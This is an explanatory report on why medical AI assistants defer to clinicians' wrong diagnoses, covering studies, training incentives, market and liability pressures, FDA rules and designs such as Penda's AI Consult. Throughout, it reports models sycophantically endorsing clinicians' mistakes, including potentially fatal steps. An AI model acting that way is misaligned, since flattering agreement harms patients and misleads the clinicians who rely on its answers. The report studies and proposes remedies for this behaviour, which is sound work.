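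The way a user introduces a wrong suggestion can greatly affect a model's accuracy. In *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs*, Christophe, Abdul and colleagues (2026) added a wrong suggestion to medical exam questions. When the suggestion began with "I think the correct answer is", the accuracy of the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 fell by about 4 percentage points. It fell by about 20 points when the user also claimed to be a medical expert. The effect was much smaller when the researchers removed this claim from the user's message and instead stated in the model's standing instructions that it was assisting a medical expert.

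Tests based on exam questions may exaggerate how readily models change their answers under pressure. In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) put ten models under increasing pressure over several messages. All ten changed their answers more readily on clear multiple-choice questions than on ambiguous diagnostic cases. Google's Gemini models resisted most, followed by OpenAI's models and then Anthropic's.

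### Whether newer models resist more

The range of results in the study by Lopez and colleagues suggests that sycophancy toward clinicians is not inevitable. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points from misleading input without extended reasoning, but between 1.7 and 4.4 points at its higher reasoning settings. Christophe and colleagues also found that larger models in Alibaba's Qwen 3 family resisted wrong suggestions better than smaller ones.

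But a specialist's opinion swayed Claude Sonnet 5 slightly more often than it swayed the much older GPT-4o. The kind of pressure can also matter as much as the model, so a model that does well on one test may do badly on another. GPT-4o lost only 2.4 points of accuracy when a user casually suggested a wrong exam answer, but gave up nearly all its correct diagnoses when a simulated clinician argued against them.

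Greater resistance doesn't necessarily mean better judgment. The reasoning versions of GPT-5 also rejected most correct arguments, as described earlier. If training on ratings made models give way more to everyone, the remedy would be to make them better at telling when the user is right, not just more resistant.

### Causes other than ratings

Language models may defer to clinicians for reasons other than ratings. A clinician's list of possible diagnoses is useful evidence, because the clinician has often examined the patient and is often right. A model that ignored the list would make avoidable mistakes. But it is hard for a model to use the list without also leaving out the diagnoses that the clinician omitted.

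Developers can also introduce a preference for agreement when they replace human raters with a language model that scores answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, that would lead such a judge to favour sycophantic answers. They trained a small model using criteria that either emphasised or played down each value. Emphasising the values raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points, a small effect given that the researchers had picked values likely to cause it. Values picked at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

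Information about the user had a larger effect. Placing a profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models, without any further training. Conversation that revealed a person's characteristics also increased it, even when that person was not the user, while long analytical text on other subjects slightly reduced it. A clinical assistant that remembers a doctor's specialty, opinions and past cases might become more agreeable over time, even if the doctor never rates an answer.

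Lopez and colleagues attribute much of the behaviour they observed to training for consumer use rather than clinical work. This is plausible, but their experiments tested only finished models and could not isolate the cause. A direct test would train two copies of the same model on clinicians' ratings of the same answers. The clinicians would rate the answers before learning the true diagnosis for one copy, and after learning it for the other. If only the first copy became more likely to endorse clinicians' mistakes, the timing of the ratings would be the cause.

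### Fine-tuning and prompting

To cancel the reward for agreement, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a user who is wrong. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic. In the worked example, it would be 0.5, equal to the gap, and wrong agreement would fall from 54% to 30%. It would not fall further because 30% was the rate before training, and the penalty only undoes the effect of training.

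To apply the penalty, developers need to know when the user is wrong, because penalizing all agreement would also penalize the model for supporting doctors who are right. They could use past cases in which the diagnosis is certain. They would also need a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when an answer endorses a mistake by leaving something out. Shapira and colleagues have worked out the penalty mathematically but have not tested it in training.

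Another approach is fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples. *When helpfulness backfires* concerns models that comply with illogical medical requests because they put helpfulness ahead of accuracy. For example, a user might request a leaflet advising patients to replace a brand-name drug with a "safer" generic that contains the same ingredient. Fine-tuning made models less likely to comply with such requests.

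This shows that developers can reduce undue compliance when a model already has the knowledge needed to identify the error. It is weaker evidence about difficult diagnoses, where a doctor's mistaken suggestion may fit most of the symptoms and the model may have no certain fact that contradicts it.

Hospitals usually cannot retrain a model, but they can change its instructions. Lopez and colleagues tried telling three models that the clinician was inexperienced, adding a statement that the clinician was not confident in their reasoning, or both. All three approaches removed the loss in accuracy that misleading input had caused in GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, only the statement about inexperience, used alone, did so. The other two helped, but its accuracy remained statistically significantly lower than without any clinician input. The models still benefited as much as before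 from an expert's input.

A doctor who is confidently wrong will not volunteer such a statement. But a hospital could add it to every request automatically, since the statement did not reduce the benefit of good input. It might work less well in longer conversations, where the doctor's own messages could make their confidence obvious.

The instructions reduced the most dangerous suggestions less reliably. Across the three models, the share of mildly harmful steps that a model repeated at least once fell from 53% to 21%. The share for potentially fatal steps fell only from 30% to 24%, and one approach made GPT-5 repeat more of them.

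Running a model many times and keeping only the steps that appear in more than half of its answers worked better against the worst suggestions. Across all 21 configurations, this cut the average share of potentially fatal steps that the models repeated from 32% to 5%. It also kept 73% of the helpful steps that an expert had proposed. However, GPT-4o repeated some dangerous suggestions so consistently that 30% of the potentially fatal ones remained.

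## Whether the market rewards assistants that agree

Even if developers never trained on ratings, agreeable assistants could still win out if buyers and users kept them and dropped the others. This could happen without anyone wanting flattery, as long as the people who choose clinical software noticed the annoyance of being contradicted more than the mistakes it prevents.

### Users, payers and patients

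Clinicians use the software, hospitals often pay for it, and patients bear most of the harm if it fails. Each group could reward or punish an assistant differently for disagreeing with clinicians.

| | What they notice | How they could reward disagreement | How they could punish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Each contradiction, but often not who was right | Keep using a tool that has caught their mistakes | Ignore it, complain or use another tool |
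| Hospital | Fees, complaints, override rates and lawsuits | Pay for a tool that prevents errors | Switch off unpopular warnings or end the contract |
| Insurer | The cost of tests and treatment | Pay for software that questions unnecessary care | Refuse to fund software that leads to more care |
| Patient | The outcome, but rarely the software's part in it | Sue a doctor who dismissed a correct warning | Complain about needless tests |

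The table lists possibilities, not findings. When an assistant disagrees needlessly, the clinician immediately loses time and can complain. Useful disagreement mainly benefits the patient, who will probably never hear of it. The market could therefore undervalue disagreement even if clinicians don't particularly like agreement.

### How hospitals decide which alerts to keep

Hospitals already use clinicians' reactions to decide which warnings to review. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes one such programme, which Al Wahsh led at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. From January to June 2023, the group's record system generated 51 million alerts in its hospitals, 93% of them passive or never displayed. About 1,500 different alerts interrupted staff, and 11 of these accounted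 for nearly half of all overrides. The review left out drug interaction and drug allergy alerts.

The team showed the most overridden alerts to a panel of more than 30 clinicians, managers and technical staff. The panel discussed why each alert was needed, why staff overrode it and whether it needed more work. Four of the alerts show how different the explanations were.

| Alert | Times shown | Override rate | Panel's explanation |
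|---|---|---|---|
| Home medications not verified | 303,166 | 99% | Appears if a doctor opens the list before the pharmacist has finished |
| Suicidal thoughts (for nurses) | 141,431 | 98% | Responds to long-standing diagnoses such as depression, and offers no action to take |
| Incomplete blood transfusion record | 117,186 | 96% | Asks for documentation that staff cannot complete at that point |
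| Early screening for discharge needs | 120,552 | 86% | Compliance rules require the interruption |

A hospital that retired every alert with an override rate above 95% would remove the first three. Removing the suicide alert would spare nurses 138,720 overrides in six months, but it would also remove the 2,711 alerts they acted on. Some of those patients may have needed the assessment. The panel objected to the alert's design, not its purpose, and Al Wahsh and colleagues did not check how many of the overrides were right.

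At the Harvard-affiliated practices described earlier, a rule that retired alerts with an override rate above 75% would have removed both the allergy alerts, which prescribers were usually right to dismiss, and the kidney alerts, which they were usually wrong to dismiss.

The Mayo team used override rates only to choose which alerts to examine. It studied one in detail, a warning that a patient's isolation precautions did not match their infection. Overrides of this alert rose sharply in April 2023, around the time the hospitals stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. Bedside nurses at the site with the most overrides thought policing isolation was not their job. The team recommended sending the alert silently to infection control staff instead.

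That would keep the warning but stop showing it to the people who disliked it. Whether patients would benefit depends on whether infection control staff act on it in time, and Al Wahsh and colleagues report no figures from after the change. Their study documents that frequent overrides lead a hospital to reconsider a warning, but the claim that hospitals lose useful warnings this way is an inference.

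Hospitals may also keep unpopular warnings. About half of the interruptions at Mayo came from alerts with a regulatory or compliance purpose, which the hospital could not easily drop. The Australian hospitals that Baysari approached were reluctant to keep drug interaction alerts switched off.

### How one vendor measures success and earns money

OpenEvidence, an American company, offers doctors an assistant that answers questions using medical journals and guidelines. Stenlund (2026) reports in *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA* that two-thirds of American doctors use it and that investors value the company at $15 billion, but that doubts are growing about the assistant's reliability in treatment decisions.

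OpenEvidence is free to clinicians. More than 757,000 of them use it regularly, and the company earns money from drug advertising (MedCity News, *Thunderstruck By OpenEvidence’s $12B Valuation?*, 2026). The ads are short videos matched to what the doctor is searching for (eWeek, *‘ChatGPT for Doctors’ Startup OpenEvidence Secures $12B Valuation*). UpToDate, a competing reference tool, carries no advertising (EMARKETER, *Openevidence Trends & Statistics*).

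The investment research firm Sacra estimates that OpenEvidence's annualised revenue was $150 million at the end of 2025, when clinicians were consulting the assistant about 18 million times a month. That is about 70 cents per consultation, or $200 a year per regular user. The company earns this money when doctors come back, whether or not the last answer improved a patient's care.

The company also presents doctors' preferences as evidence of success. Its July 2026 press release announced that physicians in an independent Stanford–Harvard study had chosen its product over all other AI chatbots combined (OpenEvidence, 2026). Physicians may have chosen it because it was more accurate, faster or better sourced. Neither their choice nor the number of consultations measures how often the assistant corrected a doctor or repeated a doctor's mistake.

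Clinicians' use of the assistant could directly affect how it behaves if the developer trains on that use. According to an earlier profile by the research firm Sacra, the assistant uses reinforcement learning from clinician feedback. If so, this would connect market pressure to the rating pressure described in the previous section. The profile is Sacra's account rather than the company's, and it does not specify the kind of feedback.

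OpenEvidence is a single example, and vendors that sell to hospitals may have different incentives. Its business model gives it a reason to please doctors, but that is not evidence that agreeing with them pleases them.

### Whether doctors leave tools that contradict them

Doctors can adopt a free assistant without waiting for their hospital to buy it, and can abandon it just as easily, so even a slight dislike of being contradicted could matter commercially. In a hypothetical example, each doctor uses one of two assistants and consults it 24 times a month, about the average for OpenEvidence's regular users. The first assistant contradicts doctors in 20% of consultations and the second in 5%. Each contradiction has a 0.5% chance of making the doctor stop using the assistant.

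After a year, the first assistant has lost about 25% of its users and the second about 7%. No doctor in this example went looking for an agreeable assistant, and most would not notice that contradictions affected their choice. But the result depends entirely on the invented 0.5%. If doctors often discovered that the assistant had been right, contradictions could make them more likely to stay.

*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a survey of 65 radiologists who used a program to detect bleeding in the brain. Only 29% recommended continuing to use the program, and 20% agreed that it improved care. False alarms may be one of the users' objections, since about 31% agreed that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their own decisions.

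These radiologists had reason to be dissatisfied if the program was often wrong when it contradicted them. The survey doesn't show that they would have preferred a program that shared their mistakes. It also measured opinions, and a radiologist who dislikes a program may have to keep using it if their employer chose it.

### Liability for rejecting a correct finding

The threat of a lawsuit gives doctors a reason to take disagreement from an AI seriously. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment, led by Brown's Michael Bernstein, in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. They read about two radiologists being sued, one for missing a brain bleed and the other for missing an abnormality in the chest. The researchers varied whether an AI had also examined the images, what it had found, and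 whether participants learned its error rate.

| What participants read about the brain bleed | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | 33% |
| The AI found the bleed and the radiologist rejected the finding | Nearly 75% |

Rejecting a correct finding thus put the radiologist in the worst position. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* covers an earlier experiment with 2,000 American adults. Legal scholars concluded from it that doctors who follow AI advice to give a nonstandard treatment are probably safer from lawsuits than many assume. Doctors seem aware of the risk of refusing advice. In the survey about the brain-bleed program, 32% of radiologists worried about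 their legal position when they overrode the program.

This pressure discourages doctors from rejecting advice, but it does not clearly encourage them to buy software that contradicts them. A program that misses the same bleed as the radiologist is bad for the patient but may help the radiologist legally, because it leaves no record of an ignored warning. In the experiment, such a program left the radiologist in a slightly better legal position than having no AI.

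A program that finds the bleed lowers the radiologist's legal risk only if it changes the radiologist's mind often enough. Suppose the program's flag leads radiologists to correct a share *h* of the bleeds they missed. Suppose also that no corrected miss leads to a lawsuit, that every uncorrected one does, and that the chance of losing equals the share of jurors who sided with the patient. The risk is then 75% × (1 − *h*) when the program flags the bleed and 50% when the program also misses it, so the flag lowers the risk only if *h* is above one-third.

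In the experiments described earlier, clinicians who were wrong adopted correct advice in 10% to about 85% of cases. For clinicians who rarely adopt it, software that made the same mistakes they did would be legally safer than software that pointed those mistakes out. This is only an inference from mock verdicts, and hospitals may not consider it when they buy software.

The order in which the AI and the radiologist read a scan can reduce the penalty. The same group ran a second experiment with 282 mock jurors, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. When the AI flagged a scan before the radiologist's only reading, and the radiologist saw no bleed, 74.7% of jurors found against the radiologist. The share fell to 52.9% when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after the flag, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI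 reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*. At the lower rate, a program that flags the bleed reduces legal risk once radiologists correct about 6% of their misses.

A second reading takes time, though, and doctors can also protect themselves by agreeing with the AI, so liability also encourages them to follow wrong advice. Grayson Baird, a co-author, said that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of extra tests. Mock jurors' reactions to a written case may not predict real verdicts, as AJMC (2026) also notes.

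Making developers liable would change the incentives again. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that organisations of healthcare providers were lobbying for this in October 2026 for generative AI devices. A developer that had to pay for missed diagnoses would have a reason to stop its assistant from agreeing with doctors who missed them. The developer might also add so many warnings that doctors stopped reading them.

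### Accuracy as a selling point

Hospitals have reasons to want software that prevents errors, since they may face lawsuits and the cost of treating avoidable complications. To choose it, they need to know which product catches more mistakes. Usage figures don't show this, so companies also advertise results on standard tests.

Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that OpenEvidence's Darwin model achieved the first perfect score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Such tests are graded on correctness, regardless of what doctors would like to hear, so competition for high scores helps counter the pressure to make assistants popular.

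However, standard exam questions don't include a doctor's opinion for the model to agree or disagree with. Christophe and colleagues found that a wrong suggestion from a self-described expert can sharply lower a model's accuracy on such questions. A model with a perfect score on the original questions could still have this weakness. Once several products score close to 100%, the test also stops helping buyers choose between them, and popularity may matter more. Hospitals could instead ask vendors for accuracy figures from cases where the doctor's first diagnosis was wrong.

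### What US regulation requires

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, but a 2016 law exempts some decision support software. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions, which FDA (2026) explains in guidance reissued on 29 January:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
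3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

These conditions mainly guard against clinicians following wrong advice. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a presentation from March, gives automation bias as a reason for the fourth condition and describes the bias as worse when a decision is urgent. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a regulated device. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, criticises the FDA for supporting its concern with a single 2004 article from an aerospace institute. More recent medical experiments, including several described above, give better grounds for the concern.

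The January revision made it easier to sell software that gives a single answer. Under the 2022 guidance, exempt software had to offer more than one option. The FDA now intends not to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Single answers could make disagreement more visible, because a doctor can often find their own diagnosis in a list but can't overlook a single answer that differs from it.

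Developers can still avoid regulation by making urgent or forceful advice gentler, so the rules may encourage a softer tone. They don't directly reward agreement with the doctor, because the exemption does not depend on what the doctor thinks. Advice can contradict a diagnosis through a polite list of alternatives or endorse it through a forceful directive.

Future rules might require more direct tests for undue agreement. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the abilities the FDA proposes to test include resistance to over-reassurance and to premature closure, which means settling on a diagnosis before considering the alternatives. Developers could test for premature closure by giving an assistant a doctor's confident but wrong diagnosis and checking whether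 it raises others.

For now these are only ideas. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* explicitly proposes no policy change, and the law firm Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years (*FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). The FDA paper also leaves open which assistants count as devices, so some popular ones might never face such a test.

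### How colleagues judge doctors who use AI

Doctors may also choose tools with their reputation in mind. For *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins, an American health system, to judge a doctor in a short written case. The doctor always recommended the same new drug for a patient with diabetes, but used no AI in one version, relied on generative AI as the main decision tool in another, and used it only to verify a decision in the third.

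| Average rating | No AI | AI to verify | AI as main tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical skill (1–7) | 5.93 | 4.99 | 3.79 |
| Overall competence (1–7) | 5.99 | 4.94 | 3.71 |
| Healthcare experience provided (1–5) | 4.48 | 3.72 | 3.08 |

Describing the AI as a verification tool removed a little over half of the penalty in ratings of clinical skill. The same clinicians rated generative AI as moderately useful for accurate assessment, so they did not penalize its use simply because they thought it was worthless. Yang and colleagues point out that reputation matters because doctors often depend on colleagues for referrals.

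Colleagues' disapproval of relying on AI could favour tools that merely confirm a doctor's plan. Doctors who change a plan because the assistant disagreed may seem to have depended on it, while those whose plan it endorsed can truthfully say they only used it as a check. An agreeable assistant would also spare doctors from having to choose between losing colleagues' respect by following AI and risking a lawsuit by rejecting it.

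But the experiment did not test any of this, because the clinicians never read about an assistant that contradicted the doctor. Checking a decision is useful only if the check can find a mistake, and colleagues might admire a doctor who finds one and corrects it. Someone who prefers to use AI after making a decision may therefore still want it to disagree. Researchers could test this by adding one version in which the assistant confirms the doctor's plan, one in which it objects and the doctor changes the plan, and one in which it objects and the doctor keeps the plan.

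The penalty may also have shrunk since the clinicians answered in August and September 2024. Assistants have become more widespread, and colleagues may think less badly of a doctor for using a tool that most of them use too. The clinicians were also volunteers from a mailing list of about 4,000.

### Data that would show selection for agreement

None of this evidence shows a doctor or hospital choosing an assistant because it agreed with clinicians. A vendor could test for this preference among doctors by asking them to record a diagnosis before consulting the assistant, then comparing it with the assistant's answer and the eventual diagnosis. The vendor could then compare doctors whose mistake the assistant repeated with doctors whose mistake it corrected. If the first group were more likely to keep using the product, and the two groups had similar patients and earlier use, the market would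 be rewarding assistants for confirming doctors' mistakes.

A randomized trial would be more convincing. A vendor could randomly assign doctors to one of two versions that are equally accurate overall, one of which agrees with them more often both when they are right and when they are wrong, and compare how many in each group still use the product after six months. For hospitals, researchers could compare each product's contract renewal rate with how often it contradicts doctors, after adjusting for price and independently measured accuracy.

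Alert programmes would be the easiest to study first, because hospitals already keep the logs. Before deciding which alerts to retire, a hospital could have reviewers judge a sample of overrides for each one. If the hospital retired alerts that clinicians were mostly wrong to override as often as those they were mostly right to override, it would be removing warnings because they were unwelcome, whether or not they were useful.

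## Designs that make disagreement useful

An assistant that contradicts clinicians helps patients only if clinicians respond well to it. Disagreement is useful when it changes more wrong decisions than right ones and takes no more time than clinicians can spare.

Clinicians can be good at telling correct advice from incorrect advice and still make more mistakes with advice than without it. Suppose software contradicts a doctor about 100 patients, and the doctor is right about 90 of them and the software about the other 10. If the doctor switches to the software's answer in half of the 10 cases where it is right and a tenth of the 90 where it is wrong, the switches correct 5 mistakes and create 9.

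Decision-support software can be designed to flag a disagreement only when a serious mistake is likely. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied such a system at 12 German breast-screening sites, where two radiologists read each woman's images independently. If a radiologist reads the images as normal but the software classifies them as highly suspicious, its "safety net" marks the suspicious region, and the radiologist has to accept or reject the suggestion. The safety net shows nothing before the radiologist has made that reading.

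Among 260,739 women, radiologists saw a safety net alert for 2,233 and accepted it for 1,077. Of those 1,077 women, 541 had further tests and 204 had breast cancer. The second radiologist might have caught some of those cancers anyway, and nobody knows how many of the rejected alerts were for women with cancer. Examinations with an alert took a median of 99 seconds to read, compared with 30 seconds for those the software had classed as neither normal nor highly suspicious. The extra time seems small overall, since the alerts affected fewer than 1% of women.

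### AI Consult at Penda Health

AI Consult applies a similar idea to primary care at Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, a practitioner with about three years of training. In the first version of the tool, clinicians had to click a button to get feedback from a language model. They used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

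The second version, introduced in January 2025, checks the notes automatically whenever the clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the medications. GPT-4o then returns one of three responses. A green tick means no concerns. The clinician can open or ignore a yellow bell. A red pop-up flags a safety-critical problem, and the clinician must view and acknowledge it before continuing. Unlike a hard stop, the pop-up still lets the clinician keep the original decision.

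OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a case in which a clinician diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis but left out the anaemia shown on the patient's blood test. AI Consult flagged the omission, and the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the record.

Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable taking it back. Checking each section as the clinician finishes it raises the objection earlier, when changing the plan is less awkward.

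*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics. Penda randomly gave about half of its clinicians access to AI Consult, a decision support tool. Independent physicians then rated the notes from a sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7 to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7 to 18%).

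The published figures imply that the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%, and the share with a treatment error from about 57% to 49%. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14, though errors were still very common.

The median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it. At that rate, roughly an hour of extra clinician time prevented one diagnostic error and more than one treatment error.

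The physicians judged only the notes, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer ones, so some of the improvement may be in record-keeping rather than care. Physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

### Warnings left in red

Penda measured how clinicians responded to red warnings by the share of visits "left in red", meaning that AI Consult's last response in at least one category was still red. AI Consult also ran silently for clinicians without access, so Penda could calculate how many of their visits would have ended in red.

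At first the left-in-red rate was 35 to 40% in both groups, so displaying the warnings had made almost no difference. Penda then began coaching clinicians through respected colleagues at each clinic, who explained how to use the tool and presented real cases in which a red warning had improved care. Clinicians also saw their own left-in-red rate and how it ranked against their colleagues'. Some had been completing their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, and they learned to write them during the visit.

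The share left in red fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% among the others. Coaching probably explains much of the difference, but Penda had also made the software faster and reduced unnecessary warnings. In the month before coaching began, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were only 6% and 4%, and both could have been due to chance.

Clinicians using AI Consult also began to set off fewer warnings. The share of visits in which the first response in any category was red fell from 45% to 35% with AI Consult, and did not fall without it. These clinicians may have learned to avoid mistakes, or to write notes that did not trigger the software.

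Penda reviewed two deaths during the study. One patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose clinician had no access to AI Consult. The software had silently produced several red warnings recommending closer examination of the heart and lungs. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician did have access. AI Consult had recommended oxygen and another check of the infant's breathing, but this was early in the rollout, when red warnings did not always appear on the screen, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw the recommendations. Korom and colleagues judged both deaths potentially preventable if clinicians had seen and followed the warnings.

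A green tick could give false confirmation. Physicians found a diagnostic error in 21% of the visits where AI Consult's last response on the diagnosis was green, and a treatment error in 34% of those where its last response on treatment was green. The colours were still informative, since the rates after a final red were higher, at 46% and 68%. These figures include visits in which the software ran silently, so they don't show how much green ticks misled clinicians.

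Clinicians rated about an eighth of the responses, and 94.5% of those ratings were thumbs-up. That figure combines all three colours, so it doesn't show whether clinicians like being corrected. To learn whether they rate responses lower for disagreeing with them, Penda would have to compare ratings of red and green responses that were equally accurate.

### The 2026 trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI Consult improved patients' health. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

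Clinicians made better decisions with AI Consult. When Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating with the tool were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the added time was much smaller than in the earlier study. The model cost about four US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

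The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or hospital care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but this difference could be due to chance (odds ratio 0.77, interval 0.55 to 1.08). Adjustment probably reversed the direction because clinicians with AI Consult happened to see more of their patients at clinics where treatment failed more often.

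### Why better decisions did not show in outcomes

The trial was too small to detect a realistic benefit. Agweyu and colleagues had planned it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. But if treatment errors cause half of all failures, and AI Consult prevents 13% of those errors, as in the earlier study, treatment failure would fall only from 2% to 1.87%. A trial would need about 350,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, even if patients of the same clinician were no more alike than patients of different clinicians. Bilal Mateen, the senior author, put the number needed to detect a meaningful difference at about 139,000, according to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026).

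Many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, as Alastair Denniston, a co-author, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. A patient given the wrong prescription for a cold will usually feel better within two weeks anyway, and the benefits of catching a more serious condition may take longer to appear. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR in a story republished by Michigan Public about a baby who seemed to have a cold. A yellow response led Njeri to listen to the baby's heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Without the warning, the baby might still have been counted as a success after 14 days.

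Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them feedback, which left less room for improvement. Clinicians in the two groups also worked in the same clinics and could have learned from each other.

Clinicians also left much of the advice unused. The panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 918 of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 195 fully and 573 partly, and ignored 232. The panel considered the clinician's response justified in only 284 cases. Because only 232 warnings were ignored, at least 484 of the 716 unjustified responses came from clinicians who had followed some or all of the advice. A hospital that counted partial acceptance as success would have reported an acceptance rate of 77%.

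The trial does not rule out that AI Consult helps patients. Its results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

### Who goes first, and a synthesis of both views

AI Consult comments on a clinician's draft. The system in the trial by Everett and colleagues also generates its own assessment, then produces the table described earlier, which summarizes where it and the physician agree and differ.

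As described earlier, overall scores were similar whether physicians saw the assistant's opinion before or after giving their own. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts most likely to affect a patient, physicians scored 8.9 percentage points higher when the assistant went first (interval 1.1 to 16). Cases averaged about ten and a half minutes with the assistant first and eleven and a half with it second, a difference that could be due to chance.

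The changes can be counted directly in the group that answered first. After consulting the assistant, these physicians improved their score for the diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12, usually by a single point. By this count, the disagreement was clearly useful. However, the assistant alone scored 87%, compared with 75% for unaided physicians, so deferring to it was usually a reasonable choice. Showing physicians a less accurate assistant's answer before they give their own could do more harm.

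It is less certain how much the synthesis contributed. In an earlier trial with the same cases, access to ordinary GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' scores, and Everett and colleagues credit their collaborative design for the difference. But about a third of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the newer one, and neither trial compared the same assistant with and without a synthesis.

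A synthesis is also less valuable if the assistant's opinion depends on the physician's. When physicians answered first, they pasted the case into the assistant with their own answers, and it often repeated their diagnoses. A developer could prevent this by sending the model only the case, saving its answer, and then revealing the physician's. That should be more reliable than instructing the model to ignore an answer it has already received.

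### Independent judgments with a human tiebreaker

Independent aggregation goes further by keeping the AI's answer from the clinician as well. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, describe a version called the hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A clinician judges the case without seeing the AI's answer.
2. The AI judges the same case without receiving the clinician's answer.
3. If they agree, that answer is final.
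4. If they differ, a second person judges the case without AI advice, and that judgment decides.

In one design, a second person votes only when the clinician and the AI disagree. With only two possible answers, this gives the same result as a majority vote among all three but takes less time. If the AI never receives the clinician's opinion, it also can't defer to it.

Berger and colleagues simulated this procedure with ten existing datasets, four of them medical, by pairing people who had judged the same cases without help. The procedure was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten, by an average of 4.45 percentage points (range 0.2 to 6.6).

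The gain comes from a difference in how the two approaches settle disagreements. On average, out of every 100 cases, the AI was right and the first person wrong in about 21, and the reverse was true in about 13.

| | Ordinary AI advice | Tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI when it is right | 34% | 71% |
| Follows the AI when it is wrong | 20% | 53% |
| Mistakes corrected per 100 cases | 7.1 | 14.9 |
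| Correct answers lost per 100 cases | 2.6 | 6.9 |
| Net gain | 4.5 | 8.0 |

The tiebreaker loses more correct answers than giving people advice does, because people often get the same cases wrong as the AI. But people who receive advice stick to their first answer so often that the tiebreaker is still more accurate overall.

A formula shows how well clinicians would have to handle advice to do as well. Let *p* be each person's accuracy and *q* the AI's, and assume that everyone's errors are unrelated. The accuracy of the tiebreaker method is then

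*pq* + *p*²(1 − *q*) + *p*(1 − *p*)*q*

The three terms cover the cases where both the first person and the AI are right, where the AI is wrong but both people are right, and where only the first person is wrong. If people are right 75% of the time and the AI 80%, the method is right 86% of the time. Clinicians who reject wrong advice 80% of the time would have to accept correct advice 71% of the time to match this, about twice the observed rate.

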